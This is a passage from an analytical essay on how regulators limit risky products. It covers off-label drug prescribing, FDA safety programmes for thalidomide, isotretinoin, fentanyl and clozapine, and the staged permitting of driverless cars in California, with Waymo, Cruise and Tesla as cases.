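If doctors could prescribe drugs only as labelled, some patients would have no drug treatment. Companies have historically kept children and pregnant women out of trials because of safety concerns, so labels often don't cover them. Labels often don't cover people with rare diseases either, because there may be too few of them for a large trial. *Influence of data disclosures on physician decisions about off-label uses* cites estimates that doctors use 50% to 75% of cancer therapies off-label and that 62% of children's outpatient visits in one large study led to an off-label prescription.

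Cancer doctors also have a scientific reason to prescribe off-label. A drug approved for one type and stage of tumour may work against another that grows in a similar way, and a patient with months to live cannot wait for the company to run a trial and submit the results. For that patient, the drug should be compared with the treatments still available, and there may be none.

Doctors can also start using a drug for a purpose that regulators later approve. They used tenecteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks, to treat strokes while researchers were still comparing it with the standard drug. The FDA approved it for stroke in 2025, but only because somebody had a reason to collect the evidence.

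None of this helps justify most of the gabapentin prescriptions that Radley and colleagues counted, because bipolar disorder and chronic pain are common and researchers can run trials in adults who have them. The argument that off-label prescribing is necessary is strong for a child with a rare cancer and much weaker for an adult with a common condition, yet the law gives the doctor the same freedom in both cases.

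### Why the missing trial may never happen

As the earlier calculation showed, a maker has little reason to pay for a trial if doctors already prescribe its drug for the use in question. The incentive is weaker still once a drug is generic. Suppose a trial costs $20 million and approval for the new use would raise the sellers' combined profit by $30 million. A sole seller would run the trial, but one of ten equal sellers would spend $20 million to earn $3 million, because pharmacists can usually dispense any seller's version.

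Off-label use also makes it harder to recruit patients for trials. If patients can already get the drug from their own doctor, they have less reason to join a study that might give them a placebo. Widespread off-label use can prolong the lack of evidence that made it risky. The FDA counts incentives to take part in trials among the interests its approval rules protect.

### What companies may tell doctors

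Limits on promotion are the main remaining incentive for companies to run trials. If companies could promote unapproved uses more freely, they would sell more of a drug for those uses, so approval would add less to sales.

Promotion seems to affect prescribers. Price, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *What influences healthcare providers' prescribing decisions?*, surveyed 2,000 US doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Those who saw more drug promotion, paid more attention to it or had more contact with companies also reported more industry influence on their decisions. Specialists were the most likely to prescribe off-label and to do paid work for companies, such as giving talks. These are associations in self-reported data, so they don't show that paid work causes off-label prescribing.

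Free speech law limits the government's power to prosecute off-label promotion. In December 2012 a federal appeals court in New York overturned the conviction of Alfred Caronia, a sales representative who had promoted a drug for narcolepsy (a sleep disorder) for other conditions. The court held that the government cannot prosecute manufacturers under the misbranding law solely for speech promoting off-label use, according to Citeline's *Off-Label Enforcement, Not Promotion, May See First Changes After Free Speech Ruling*. The government chose not to appeal. Rawson's *The Consequences of Caronia* attributes that decision partly to the Supreme Court's broad reading of free speech. The ruling binds only courts in that region, and it does not protect false or misleading claims.

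The FDA can still use a company's words as evidence of intended use. On this view, the offence is distributing a drug for a use that nobody has reviewed, and the words only help to prove it. A company might reply that this makes little practical difference if its truthful statements make an otherwise lawful sale unlawful. But the approval system has always depended on intended use, and sellers reveal their intentions mostly by what they say.

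The FDA's 2025 guidance is meant to let companies inform doctors about unapproved uses without advertising them. A company may send doctors journal articles, clinical guidelines, textbook chapters or material from digital reference services about an unapproved use. The studies must be scientifically sound, and the company must give doctors the information they need to judge the studies' weaknesses. If the company follows these recommendations, the FDA will not treat the communication "standing alone" as evidence of a new intended use, and the company need not submit the communication to the agency when first sending it out.

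The company may add its own summary, but the FDA is warier of such summaries because no independent publisher was involved. McCarter & English's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Communications Regarding Unapproved Uses of Medical Products* explains that celebrity endorsements, emotional appeals and gifts are not protected.

A company can therefore know that doctors prescribe its drug off-label, send them sound studies that favour the practice, and never apply for approval of that use. The FDA describes its policy as a balance between doctors' need for information and companies' incentive to run trials. Citeline's *Off-Label Communication Policy 'Speech-Enabling,' FDA Legal Memo States* describes a memo in which the agency argues that the guidance enables speech and that legal challenges amount to attempts to roll back the approval process. Nobody has yet shown how the policy affects the two aims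 in practice. The FDA issued the guidance as final but marked it "not for current implementation" until the White House budget office rules on the information the guidance asks companies to collect.

The FDA has since acted on two related kinds of communication. In September 2025 it sent more than 100 enforcement letters about drug promotion, according to Latham & Watkins' *FDA Begins Crackdown on Direct to Consumer Pharmaceutical Advertising*, but the campaign was about advertising in general. In June 2026 it issued draft guidance on what drug makers may tell insurers and the committees that choose drugs for hospitals. National Law Review's *FDA Updates 8-Year-Old Payor Communications Guidance* (2026) calls the draft the most substantive update to that policy in nearly a decade. The draft matters here because insurers are one of the checks on off-label use, and they get some of their information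 from the companies they are supposed to check.

### What professional judgement needs in order to work

It is reasonable to let doctors go beyond the label because they are named on the prescription, have a licence to lose, can examine the patient and can stop the drug if things go badly. Giving most other users the same freedom would be hard to defend. The commander with the armed vehicle's checklist is also trained and answerable to someone. But a member of the public who asks a chatbot about chest pain usually has no medical training, and nobody else may know that the conversation took place.

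Training and liability are not enough, as the quetiapine answers show. Eguale and colleagues suggest displaying a drug's approval status and the quality of the evidence in the electronic record while the doctor is writing the prescription. Doctors would then see the information when they can act on it, but this would do less to influence those who already know the evidence is thin and prescribe anyway because the patient wants something.

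The larger gap is in feedback, because US doctors generally don't have to record why they prescribe a drug. Even a large prescription database may therefore not show which uses are off-label. Drug safety agencies collect reports of suspected side effects, but these don't show how many people took the drug for each use. Fifty reports of serious harm would mean a rate of 5% among 1,000 patients but 0.05% among 100,000. *Off-Label Medication* notes that the European reporting system identified 820 serious adverse events from off-label use between 2001 and 2004, of which 130 were fatal. Without patient numbers for each use, nobody can calculate r(c) from those figures.

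Quebec's records come closer, because they contain the reason for each prescription and the reason for stopping it. Researchers used them to compare thousands of off-label prescriptions written by individual doctors who had not seen any pattern themselves. Such records can't replace trials when the harm resembles the ordinary course of a disease, as it did in dementia, but they can show which unapproved uses are common enough to deserve a trial. A public insurer that pays for such a use would have more reason than the drug's maker to fund the trial, because the insurer saves money if the drug turns out not to work.

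## Restricting who may use a product and checking that they comply

For a small number of drugs, the FDA supplements the label and doctors' judgement with a required safety programme called a *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* (REMS). The US Code's *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies* (2016) lets the FDA require one when it is necessary for the drug's benefits to outweigh its risks. The company that sells the drug proposes and runs the programme, and the FDA approves it.

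### What a programme can require

According to *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*, an FDA perspective for family doctors, about 75 programmes existed in late 2014, and 36 of them only informed people, through letters, websites and fact sheets. The other 39 also had what the law calls "elements to assure safe use". These can restrict a drug's sale and distribution to patients with prescriptions from authorised doctors or pharmacies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS)* (2017).

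Under the strictest programmes, doctors must study the risks and enrol before they can prescribe the drug. Pharmacies must also train their staff and enrol, and wholesalers may ship only to enrolled pharmacies. Patients sign an agreement, and each time before the drug is dispensed, someone must confirm a condition such as a negative pregnancy test. The company reports periodically to the FDA on whether the programme is meeting its goals.

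Requiring a test result is a stronger check than requiring a doctor's signature on a form, because the result provides evidence about the patient who is about to take the drug, while the signature shows only that the doctor has accepted a rule.

### One known exposure under the thalidomide programme

Thalidomide was a popular sedative outside the United States until 1961, when its makers withdrew it because it caused severe birth defects. The FDA approved it in 1998 for a skin complication of leprosy, on condition that the company, Celgene, sold it only through a restricted programme. Most patients now take it for cancer.

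A programme document published by the FDA (2013) requires women who could become pregnant to use two forms of birth control and have a negative pregnancy test in the 24 hours before the first prescription. They then take a test every week for four weeks, and every two or four weeks after that. Each month they also answer a telephone survey before the doctor can write the next prescription. Doctors must request authorisation from the company, which gives it some influence over them. If a doctor ignores its questions about a pregnancy, the company raises the matter at that doctor's next request.

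*Thalidomide use in the US* (2006) reviewed the programme's first six years. About 124,000 patients had registered, including about 6,000 women who could become pregnant. Seventy-two of these women had a positive pregnancy test, but 69 of the results were false positives. Of the other three women, two were found to be pregnant before they received the drug. The third had initially tested negative but was pregnant while taking it, and later miscarried.

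One exposure among 6,000 women is a very good result, although by the method used earlier for test trials, the true rate could be as high as about 0.8 per 1,000. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell how many exposures there would have been with only a warning. Patients and doctors may have been unusually careful with a drug as notorious as thalidomide.

Insurance records leave it unclear whether the required pregnancy tests are always done. In *Trends in Use and Evidence of Adherence*, Mahesri, Sarpatwari and colleagues (2024) examined claims for thalidomide and two related drugs with similar programmes. Among 1,920 women who could become pregnant and had started one of the drugs, only 12% had claims for both tests required before treatment. Of those who got a refill, 52% had a claim for a test within seven days of it. The true figures are probably higher, because some tests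 may not have been billed separately, and Mahesri and colleagues call for further investigation instead of concluding that doctors skipped the tests. But a system that authorises prescriptions based on doctors' reports does not check the tests themselves, and these claims do little to confirm that the reports were accurate.

### Four attempts to prevent pregnancies on isotretinoin

Isotretinoin treats severe acne but causes severe birth defects. Far more people take it than take thalidomide, and about half of isotretinoin users could become pregnant. The FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Isotretinoin Products* (2023) describes a series of increasingly strict schemes.

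When the drug came out in 1982, its maker relied on the label and letters to doctors. In 1988 it added education and consent forms, but by 2000 an assessment had found that 36% of women of childbearing age had not had a pregnancy test before treatment. From 2001, doctors had to put a yellow sticker on each prescription to tell the pharmacist that the patient had been counselled and tested. Pharmacists could easily check for the sticker, but they had only the doctor's word that the test had been done. Well over 90% of prescriptions carried the sticker, but about 9% of women who remembered a sticker said they had not had a test.

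The current scheme, iPLEDGE, replaced the sticker in 2006 with an authorisation number from a central system. Each month the doctor enters the test result, the counselling and the patient's two forms of contraception. The patient answers questions about the risks and names her contraception separately, and the main method has to match the doctor's entry. The system issues a number only after these steps are complete, and the pharmacy may not supply the drug without it. She gets at most 30 days' supply and has seven days from the test to collect it.

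Pharmacies almost always follow this rule. Between 2017 and 2021 they supplied the drug without authorisation for 0.6 to 2 of every 10,000 prescriptions. The programme still recorded 182 to 189 pregnancies in each reporting period, and in more than 93% of them the fetus had been exposed to the drug. Most of the women had conceived during treatment, after passing the check. A negative test shows that a woman isn't pregnant that day, but the risk over the following month depends on contraception, which pharmacists can't verify. The most common reasons given for the pregnancies were not using two methods of contraception, failed abstinence and contraceptive failure.

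In *The impact of the iPLEDGE program on isotretinoin fetal exposure* (2011), Shin, Cheetham and colleagues compared iPLEDGE with the sticker scheme. They followed 8,344 women treated by Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health system, and searched medical charts for exposed pregnancies. They found 3.11 per 1,000 courses of treatment under the sticker scheme and 2.67 under iPLEDGE. After adjustment, the risk under iPLEDGE was 24% lower, but the confidence interval ran from 64% lower to 61% higher. The study found only 29 exposures, so it can't rule out a large benefit, but it gives no good evidence of one.

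Canada's programme is voluntary, so it offers a rough comparison. A study of four provinces, summarised in *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability*, found 186 to 367 pregnancies during 102,308 courses, depending on how the researchers defined a pregnancy. That is 1.8 to 3.6 per 1,000 courses, a range that includes the Kaiser figure for iPLEDGE. The two studies counted differently, but the gap between them would probably be clearer if the compulsory system prevented most exposures that a voluntary one allows.

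The FDA's figures look better, at 0.6 to 0.9 pregnancies per 1,000 women who received at least one authorisation, but they cover later years and use a different denominator. They may also be too low, because a woman who becomes pregnant can stop treatment without telling anyone, whereas Shin and colleagues looked for pregnancies in the charts. The most direct evidence in iPLEDGE's favour is that, in each period, its tests found between 20 and 48 pregnancies in women who had not yet taken any of the drug.

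### Fentanyl and a condition that nobody checked

Fast-acting fentanyl comes as lozenges, tablets and sprays that the body absorbs through the lining of the mouth or nose. The FDA approved these products only for sudden bouts of cancer pain in patients who are *opioid-tolerant*, meaning they have taken a substantial dose of another opioid every day for at least a week. In anyone else, any dose can cause life-threatening breathing problems.

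The programme began in March 2012 and required doctors, pharmacists and patients to certify that they understood this. *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* (Rollman, Heyward and colleagues, 2019) draws on 4,877 pages of FDA documents obtained under the freedom of information law. In the companies' surveys, about nine in ten doctors knew that patients without tolerance must not take the drugs. But four years into the programme, the companies analysed insurance claims at the FDA's request and found that 12,916 of 25,322 patients (51%) had not been tolerant when they got the drug. A year later the share ranged from 34.6% to 55.4%, depending on the product.

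The surveys were weak evidence because only about 6% of the doctors contacted had replied before the companies stopped collecting answers. Even an accurate survey would have measured what doctors knew rather than what they prescribed, which was the source of the danger.

The FDA had also weakened the condition early on. Doctors originally had to sign "My patient is opioid tolerant". The companies and some doctors complained that this restricted clinical judgement, and the agency then replaced it with a statement that the doctor understood what opioid tolerance meant. A doctor could truthfully sign the new version and still prescribe to a patient without tolerance.

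The companies were responsible for finding doctors who broke the rules and could remove them from the programme. Even after their own claims analysis had found thousands of patients without tolerance, their reports listed no doctor who had prescribed to such a patient and none who had been removed. Enforcing the rules properly would have lost them about half their patients. The documents don't prove that this is why they didn't act, but the conflict of interest made them a very poor choice to enforce the rules.

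After five years, the FDA concluded that the programme was "not meeting its overall goal or most of the objectives". Rollman and colleagues found few substantive changes up to the end of 2017. In March 2019, Psychiatric News' *REMS Program for Fentanyl Formulation Found to Be Inadequate* (2019) still described the programme as due for change. In December 2020, nearly nine years after the programme started, the FDA approved new rules requiring doctors to document the patient's opioid tolerance with each outpatient prescription and pharmacies to verify it before dispensing the drug.

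The original programme may have done some good. *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program* (Fleischman, Auth and colleagues, 2019) studied prescriptions under Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older and disabled people. Before the programme, about 30% of first prescriptions went to patients without known tolerance. That share dropped by about 6 percentage points at the launch and kept falling through 2014. The paper defined tolerance more generously than the companies did, which partly explains why its figures are below 51%. Total prescribing fell by 27% at the launch but began rising again about a year later, although fewer doctors were writing the prescriptions. Over the whole period, 72% of prescriptions went to patients with no cancer diagnosis that year.

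### Clozapine returns to a warning

Clozapine is an antipsychotic for people with schizophrenia whom other drugs have not helped. It can cause severe neutropenia, a dangerous shortage of infection-fighting white blood cells. A blood test can detect the shortage before the patient falls ill. *What Is the Best Approach to Reducing Birth Defects Associated with Isotretinoin?* listed clozapine and thalidomide among the few drugs that already had stringent programmes when iPLEDGE began.

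On paper, this was the easiest of the four conditions to check. The laboratory measures the patient's blood count, the doctor reports it, and the pharmacist can see whether it is recent and high enough. But refusing to dispense clozapine could harm the patient. A person with severe schizophrenia may miss a blood test because of the illness, and stopping the drug suddenly can bring the psychosis back.

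In November 2021 a new version of the programme's computer system caused so much disruption that the FDA let pharmacies supply clozapine without an authorisation. It never restored the requirement. In November 2024 its outside advisers voted 14 to 1 that the rules on reporting and verifying blood counts were not necessary for safe use, and in February 2025 the agency announced that it no longer expected anyone to take part in the programme. It said the risk of severe neutropenia remained, but the programme was no longer needed to ensure that the drug's benefits outweighed its risks. It also said that ending the programme should make the drug easier to get. The label still recommends the blood tests, but doctors can now continue treatment after a missed test if they think stopping is more dangerous.

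### Who checks, and what a refusal costs

| Drug | What could be checked at supply | Who did the checking | What a refusal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | A reported negative pregnancy test | The maker, with enrolled pharmacies | The maker lost few sales, because about 5% of patients could become pregnant |
| Isotretinoin | An authorisation number based on the test, counselling and contraception | A central system run for the makers, with enrolled pharmacies | Usually a delayed sale |
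| Fentanyl, before the 2020 changes | Enrolment and signatures, but not tolerance | The makers, after the event | About half of the makers' patients |
| Clozapine, before November 2021 | A recent blood count | Pharmacies, through the makers' system | A small sale for the pharmacy, and possibly a relapse for the patient |

Sellers ran all four programmes, so a seller's involvement doesn't by itself explain why one worked better than another. Celgene had a lot to lose from a single birth defect and little to lose from turning a patient away. The fentanyl makers had a lot to lose from turning patients away and little to lose from an overdose, which might never be traced to the patient's lack of opioid tolerance. The companies later found patients without that tolerance in insurance claims, so the information needed for a check existed, but nobody had to look at it before the pharmacy handed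 over the drug.

### Delays and patients who go without

In each reporting period, the iPLEDGE system refused authorisation between about 970,000 and 2.3 million times for women who could become pregnant, and between about 330,000 and 910,000 times for men. The system can refuse one prescription several times before authorising it, so the number of patients affected was far lower. The most common reason for refusal was that the patient hadn't yet answered the monthly questions.

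Men had to enrol although they can't become pregnant. The FDA defends this by saying that a pharmacist can't tell from a name who could become pregnant, and that enrolment makes the doctor consider whether the patient could. It is harder to defend the rule that doctors had to record counselling every month for patients who could not become pregnant. In the year to February 2023, a missing record of this kind caused 72% to 78% of refusals for these patients.

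Another rule made women who didn't collect their first prescription within seven days wait at least 19 days from their last pregnancy test before taking another test. It delayed 15% to 20% of those who could become pregnant. If about 150,000 of them started treatment each year, the rule caused at least 110,000 delays over five years. Tests during the wait found 12 pregnancies over roughly the same period, or about one for every 10,000 delays. An immediate second test might have found some of these too.

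Patients also depend on the system working. When iPLEDGE moved to a new platform in December 2021, many users couldn't log in or reach the call centre. According to the FDA's *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*, the problems were still interrupting treatment a month later. The FDA proposed two temporary solutions, but the manufacturers said they could not introduce them quickly.

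In February 2026 the agency approved looser rules, which took effect in August. They abolish the 19-day wait and the monthly record of counselling for patients who can't become pregnant, and let doctors accept home pregnancy tests once treatment has begun. The pharmacist sees the same authorisation number as before, but it can now be based on a photograph sent by the patient. FDA reviewers had advised against home tests in 2023. One institution had found that 15.7% of 89 patients falsified their results during the pandemic, and in published cases patients submitted a stock photograph from the internet or used the same picture repeatedly. However, the number of reported pregnancies had stayed stable while home tests were allowed.

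### Whether anyone measures the effect

In *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data To Determine Whether Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2013), the US health department's inspector general reviewed company assessments of 49 programmes and reported that the FDA had found only seven to be meeting all their goals. The other 42 had not necessarily failed, because nearly half of the assessments lacked information that the FDA had asked for. The agency had no reliable method for judging whether the programmes worked, and it could request specific data on effectiveness but not require them.

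The inspector general made seven recommendations. Two, on seeking legal power to enforce the assessment plans and on reviewing assessments promptly, were marked as implemented only on 31 March 2025, twelve years later. The first was only for the FDA to seek the power, so marking it as implemented does not mean that Congress has granted that power. In a later report on opioids, the inspector general again asked for simpler enforcement powers, this time to punish minor violations, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Needs ‘More Streamlined’ REMS Enforcement Authority, Inspector General Says*.

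Vague goals make the problem worse. The FDA's reviewers concluded that iPLEDGE had met its goal of preventing fetal exposure in five successive periods, partly because the number of exposed pregnancies was stable, although there were at least 169 in each period. The number would also be stable if the programme had no effect. For fentanyl, the FDA set no numerical target for reducing harm, but it agreed with the companies that 65% correct answers in the surveys would show adequate understanding.

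A regulator could learn more by introducing a programme in some regions before others, or by relaxing one rule at a time and watching the result. The use of home pregnancy tests during the pandemic was close to such an experiment, but iPLEDGE didn't record which patients used them, so nobody could compare those patients with the rest.

### A warning, a check or no approval

A warning is enough when the doctor can judge the risk for each patient and refusing treatment could do as much harm as the side effect. The FDA now takes this view of clozapine. Warnings work badly when the people who ignore them rarely see the resulting harm, as happened with antipsychotics in dementia.

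A check is worth requiring when the harm is severe and the condition is a fact that someone can confirm before supply. The regulator should require evidence of that fact, such as a laboratory result or a record of earlier opioid prescriptions, because signatures are easy to collect and prove little. It should also assign the check to someone who doesn't lose by refusing. For fentanyl, an insurer would have been a better choice than the manufacturers, since it holds the patient's prescription history and saves money whenever it declines to pay. Insurers also have reasons to refuse too often, so patients would need a quick appeal.

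Refusing approval is the only way to prevent every exposure. When advisers reviewed iPLEDGE, the isotretinoin programme, in 2011, their chair said that "there will be failures no matter what you do" short of banning the drug. A ban would prevent the 170 to 180 exposed pregnancies reported to the programme in a typical period, but would deny the drug to more than 300,000 new patients a year, about half of whom can't become pregnant. The case for refusal is stronger when most use falls outside the approved uses and nobody will check. By the companies' own count, fast-acting fentanyl had reached that point by the fourth year of its programme. The FDA could reasonably have told the companies to check that patients were opioid-tolerant before each supply or stop selling the drugs.

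## Building limits into the system and widening them in stages

A self-driving car can check some of its own conditions of approval because it has a clock, a map and sensors, and its software can prevent it from driving when a condition isn't met. With a fentanyl tablet, by contrast, a person has to check the patient, because the drug acts on anyone who swallows it.

### A question narrow enough to test

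Nobody can test whether a car is safe everywhere, so engineers specify its operational design domain, which is the set of streets, speeds and weather conditions it is designed to drive in. The regulator can then ask whether the car is safe under those conditions. In the earlier notation, the domain is the set A, defined precisely enough for software to check whether the car's current conditions fall within it.

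In June 2022 Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, received California's first permit to charge fares for rides in driverless cars. According to TaxiPoint's *FULLY AUTONOMOUS FARE PAYING TAXIS ARRIVE*, the permit covered 30 cars in San Francisco. The table lists the permit's limits and gives examples of how software could check them.

| Limit in Cruise's permit | How software could check it | What remains difficult |
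|---|---|---|
| Select streets in San Francisco | Position on a stored map | A road closure may force the car off them |
| At most 30 mph | Wheel sensors | Very little, since the software sets the speed |
| 10 pm to 6 am | Clock | A trip that starts at 5.50 am may run late |
| No heavy rain, fog or smoke, and no hail, sleet or snow | Cameras, laser sensors, weather reports | Someone has to decide how much fog is "heavy" |

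Software can enforce the first three limits mostly by planning, for example by refusing a trip that would end outside the permitted streets. The weather limit is harder to enforce because weather can change during a trip.

### Leaving the domain and stopping

When a car leaves its domain or an important part fails, it needs a *fallback*. Either a person takes over, or the car brings itself to a *minimal risk condition*, which California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines as a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The engineering body SAE International grades driving systems partly by who handles the fallback. At Level 2, a person supervises constantly. At Level 3, the car drives itself within its domain, but a person must take over when asked. At Level 4, the car can reach a safe stop without help.

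The software has to act before conditions become too bad. A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a needs a distance of

d = v² / (2a)

to stop. With gentle braking of 2 metres per second squared, that is about 45 metres at 30 mph and about 211 metres at 65 mph. If the software reacts only once fog has cut visibility to 100 metres, the slower car can stop within the distance it can see, but the faster one would have to brake hard and risk a collision from behind. A fog limit that is adequate on city streets may therefore be too loose on a motorway.

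California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires manufacturers to explain how a failing car will, to the extent practicable, move a safe distance from traffic. Other people can also direct a vehicle outside its domain. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) gives the example of police sending a driverless lorry off the motorway onto a route it was not designed for, where it may have to stop.

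### California's four permissions

California lets companies approach full service in steps. The requirements below are for light vehicles under the rules adopted in April 2026.

| Step | What the company may do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Drive on public roads with a trained person at the wheel | Tests in controlled conditions that imitate the domain, a safety case, cover for $5 million in damages |
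| Testing without a driver | Leave the driver's seat empty | 50,000 miles with a driver throughout the domain, records of failures, crashes and hard braking, a remote link, a plan for emergency crews |
| Deployment | Operate outside a testing programme | 50,000 miles at this stage too, an updated record, certification that the car cannot drive itself outside its domain |
| Paid passenger service | Charge fares | The deployment permit, insurance, a passenger safety plan |

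For lorries the state requires 500,000 miles at each testing stage, as the California DMV explained when it announced the rules.

The mileage requirement can reveal a grossly faulty car, but it provides little evidence about rare harm. Waymo estimates that human drivers on the streets it uses have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, an average driver would have about an 83% chance of covering 50,000 miles without one. The decision therefore depends mainly on the safety case and on the DMV's judgement that the car poses no "unreasonable risk". The law blog Inside Global Tech points out that the rules do not define this term.

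A different agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, regulates paid passenger transport and oversees the last step. Companies in its pilot programmes may carry passengers but not charge them, according to the commission's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*. To offer paid driverless rides, they must submit a plan covering matters such as how passengers find the right car and get help during a ride. The DMV's new rules did not change these requirements, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

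### How Waymo obtained a larger area

Waymo, a sister company of Google, has been through the last two steps several times. The dates come from the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

| Area | DMV approval | Approval for paid driverless service |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | By December 2022 | 10 August 2023 |
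| Parts of the Los Angeles area and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 11 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 |
| Further south on the Peninsula, including San José | 17 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 |
| More of Northern and Southern California | 21 November 2025 | 14 August 2026 |

Under the 2026 rules, a company that wants to serve a larger area must submit an updated safety case and drive at least 25,000 more test miles. It may not start service in the added area until the DMV approves.

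The latest expansion exposed a gap between the two agencies. On 20 December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff. So many requests arrived at once that answers came late, and some cars blocked the streets. San Diego's public transport agency cited the episode when it objected to Waymo's expansion, fearing that stalled cars would block its buses and trams.

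The commission's staff replied that the DMV was responsible for judging whether the cars could operate safely on public roads. The DMV had approved the larger area a month before the power cut. It could still have restricted the permit afterwards, but no step in the process required it to review its approval. The staff did ask Waymo how it would protect passengers and the public during major disruptions, and approved the plan after Waymo answered.

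### What Waymo's crash record shows

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
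|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

For the most serious category, that means about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

Waymo did this analysis itself and benefits from the result. However, the crash counts come from reports that federal regulators require, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. Waymo's research programme also published the method in a peer-reviewed journal. The paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered the first 56.7 million miles.

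One choice that favours Waymo is raising the human injury crash rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower, rather than 82% lower. Waymo's advantage was also larger in San Francisco, where it had 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, than in Los Angeles, where it had 65% fewer, mostly because the human rate was much higher in San Francisco.

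The comparison excludes motorways, and none of the cities gets much snow. It doesn't adjust for time of day, and it pools results from many software versions. It also doesn't report deaths separately, because Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a reliable comparison. The figures don't count a car that blocks an ambulance without hitting anything.

Within those limits, this is strong evidence that a robotaxi confined to its domain can be much safer than the average human driver there. It can't show how much of the benefit comes from confining the vehicles, because Waymo runs no unconfined fleet for comparison.

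### Tesla's advice to drivers

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed while a driver supervises, so it is a Level 2 system. California's permits cover only Levels 3 to 5, so Autopilot never had to go through the steps above. Tesla stated in its manual that the steering feature was meant for controlled-access highways, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere.

In May 2016 a driver using Tesla's Autopilot died near Williston, Florida, when his car hit a lorry crossing the highway. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents but can't order changes, recommended in 2017 that carmakers build in safeguards to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. In March 2019 another Tesla driver died in a very similar crash in Delray Beach, Florida. Tesla told the board that operational limits did not apply to a Level 2 system, because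 the driver decides where using it is acceptable.

This argument resembles the case for off-label prescribing, but drivers need no special training to use Autopilot, and a system that works well most of the time gives them little reason to stay alert. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can require recalls, investigated Autopilot from 2021 to 2024. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. It concluded that Autopilot's checks on drivers' attention were too weak for a system that drivers could use so freely.

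In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States for a software update. The update added more prominent warnings and extra checks on drivers who used the steering feature away from controlled-access highways, but did not confine the feature to those highways. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the remedy was adequate, citing crashes in updated cars and its own preliminary tests. Part of the remedy required owners to opt in, and drivers could easily reverse it.

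NHTSA's crash counts don't include how many miles people drove with Autopilot on unsuitable roads, so nobody can use them to calculate the extra risk of driving there with it. Comparing Tesla with Waymo wouldn't settle the question either, because Tesla sells cars to private owners who must supervise them, while Waymo runs its own fleet. But the investigations do show that advice in a manual failed to keep drivers within the intended conditions, even though the car could have used its satellite position to enforce at least the limits on which roads were suitable.

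Restricting a driver-assistance system to certain roads doesn't make drivers pay attention. Ford's BlueCruise allows hands-free driving only on mapped highways. In early 2024 it was in use during two fatal crashes on such highways, in San Antonio and Philadelphia. Both happened at night and involved stationary vehicles. A Level 2 system therefore needs to check that the driver is paying attention, as well as which road the car is on.

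Makers also have a reason to describe a system as Level 2, since this keeps it outside the permit process. The commission did not treat Tesla's robotaxi service in California as an autonomous vehicle service, according to The Rideshare Guy's *How the CPUC Handles AV Permits, Data, and Enforcement*. Under the 2026 rules, the DMV can decide a system's level using demonstrations, other agencies' reports and media coverage, not just the maker's description.

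### Twenty-two days from crash to suspension

On 10 August 2023 the commission allowed Cruise to expand its paid service in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

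The car was inside its domain throughout. Pulling out of traffic is normally a sensible way to reach a minimal risk condition, but here it added to her injuries. To respond safely, a car has to detect what has happened to it, and restricting it to certain streets and weather conditions does not ensure that it can.

Cruise met DMV officials the next day. The DMV said the company showed video only up to the first stop and did not mention the dragging. Cruise said it had shown the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that employees had meant to rely on the video to show what had happened, that poor internet connections had interfered with showing it to regulators, and that the employees had not pointed out the dragging. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation.

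The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and obtained the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing with immediate effect. It said the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise's permission from the commission to carry passengers depends on the DMV's permit, so that permission was suspended too.

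The DMV acted 22 days after the crash and 11 days after it received the video, while the FDA took nearly nine years to require a real check on opioid tolerance for fast-acting fentanyl. The DMV had an easier job, because one company controlled every car and one order could stop them all without depriving patients of treatment. But its speed also depended on learning what had happened, and it had at first relied on the company it was supposed to supervise for that information.

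The 2026 rules deal with only part of this problem. Manufacturers must now explain in their safety case how they collect and analyse data after a crash, and the DMV can suspend a permit if a manufacturer doesn't answer its questions. But the required data recorder only has to store sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision. The dragging happened after the collision, so a recorder that met this minimum could have missed it.

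### Events that the domain does not describe

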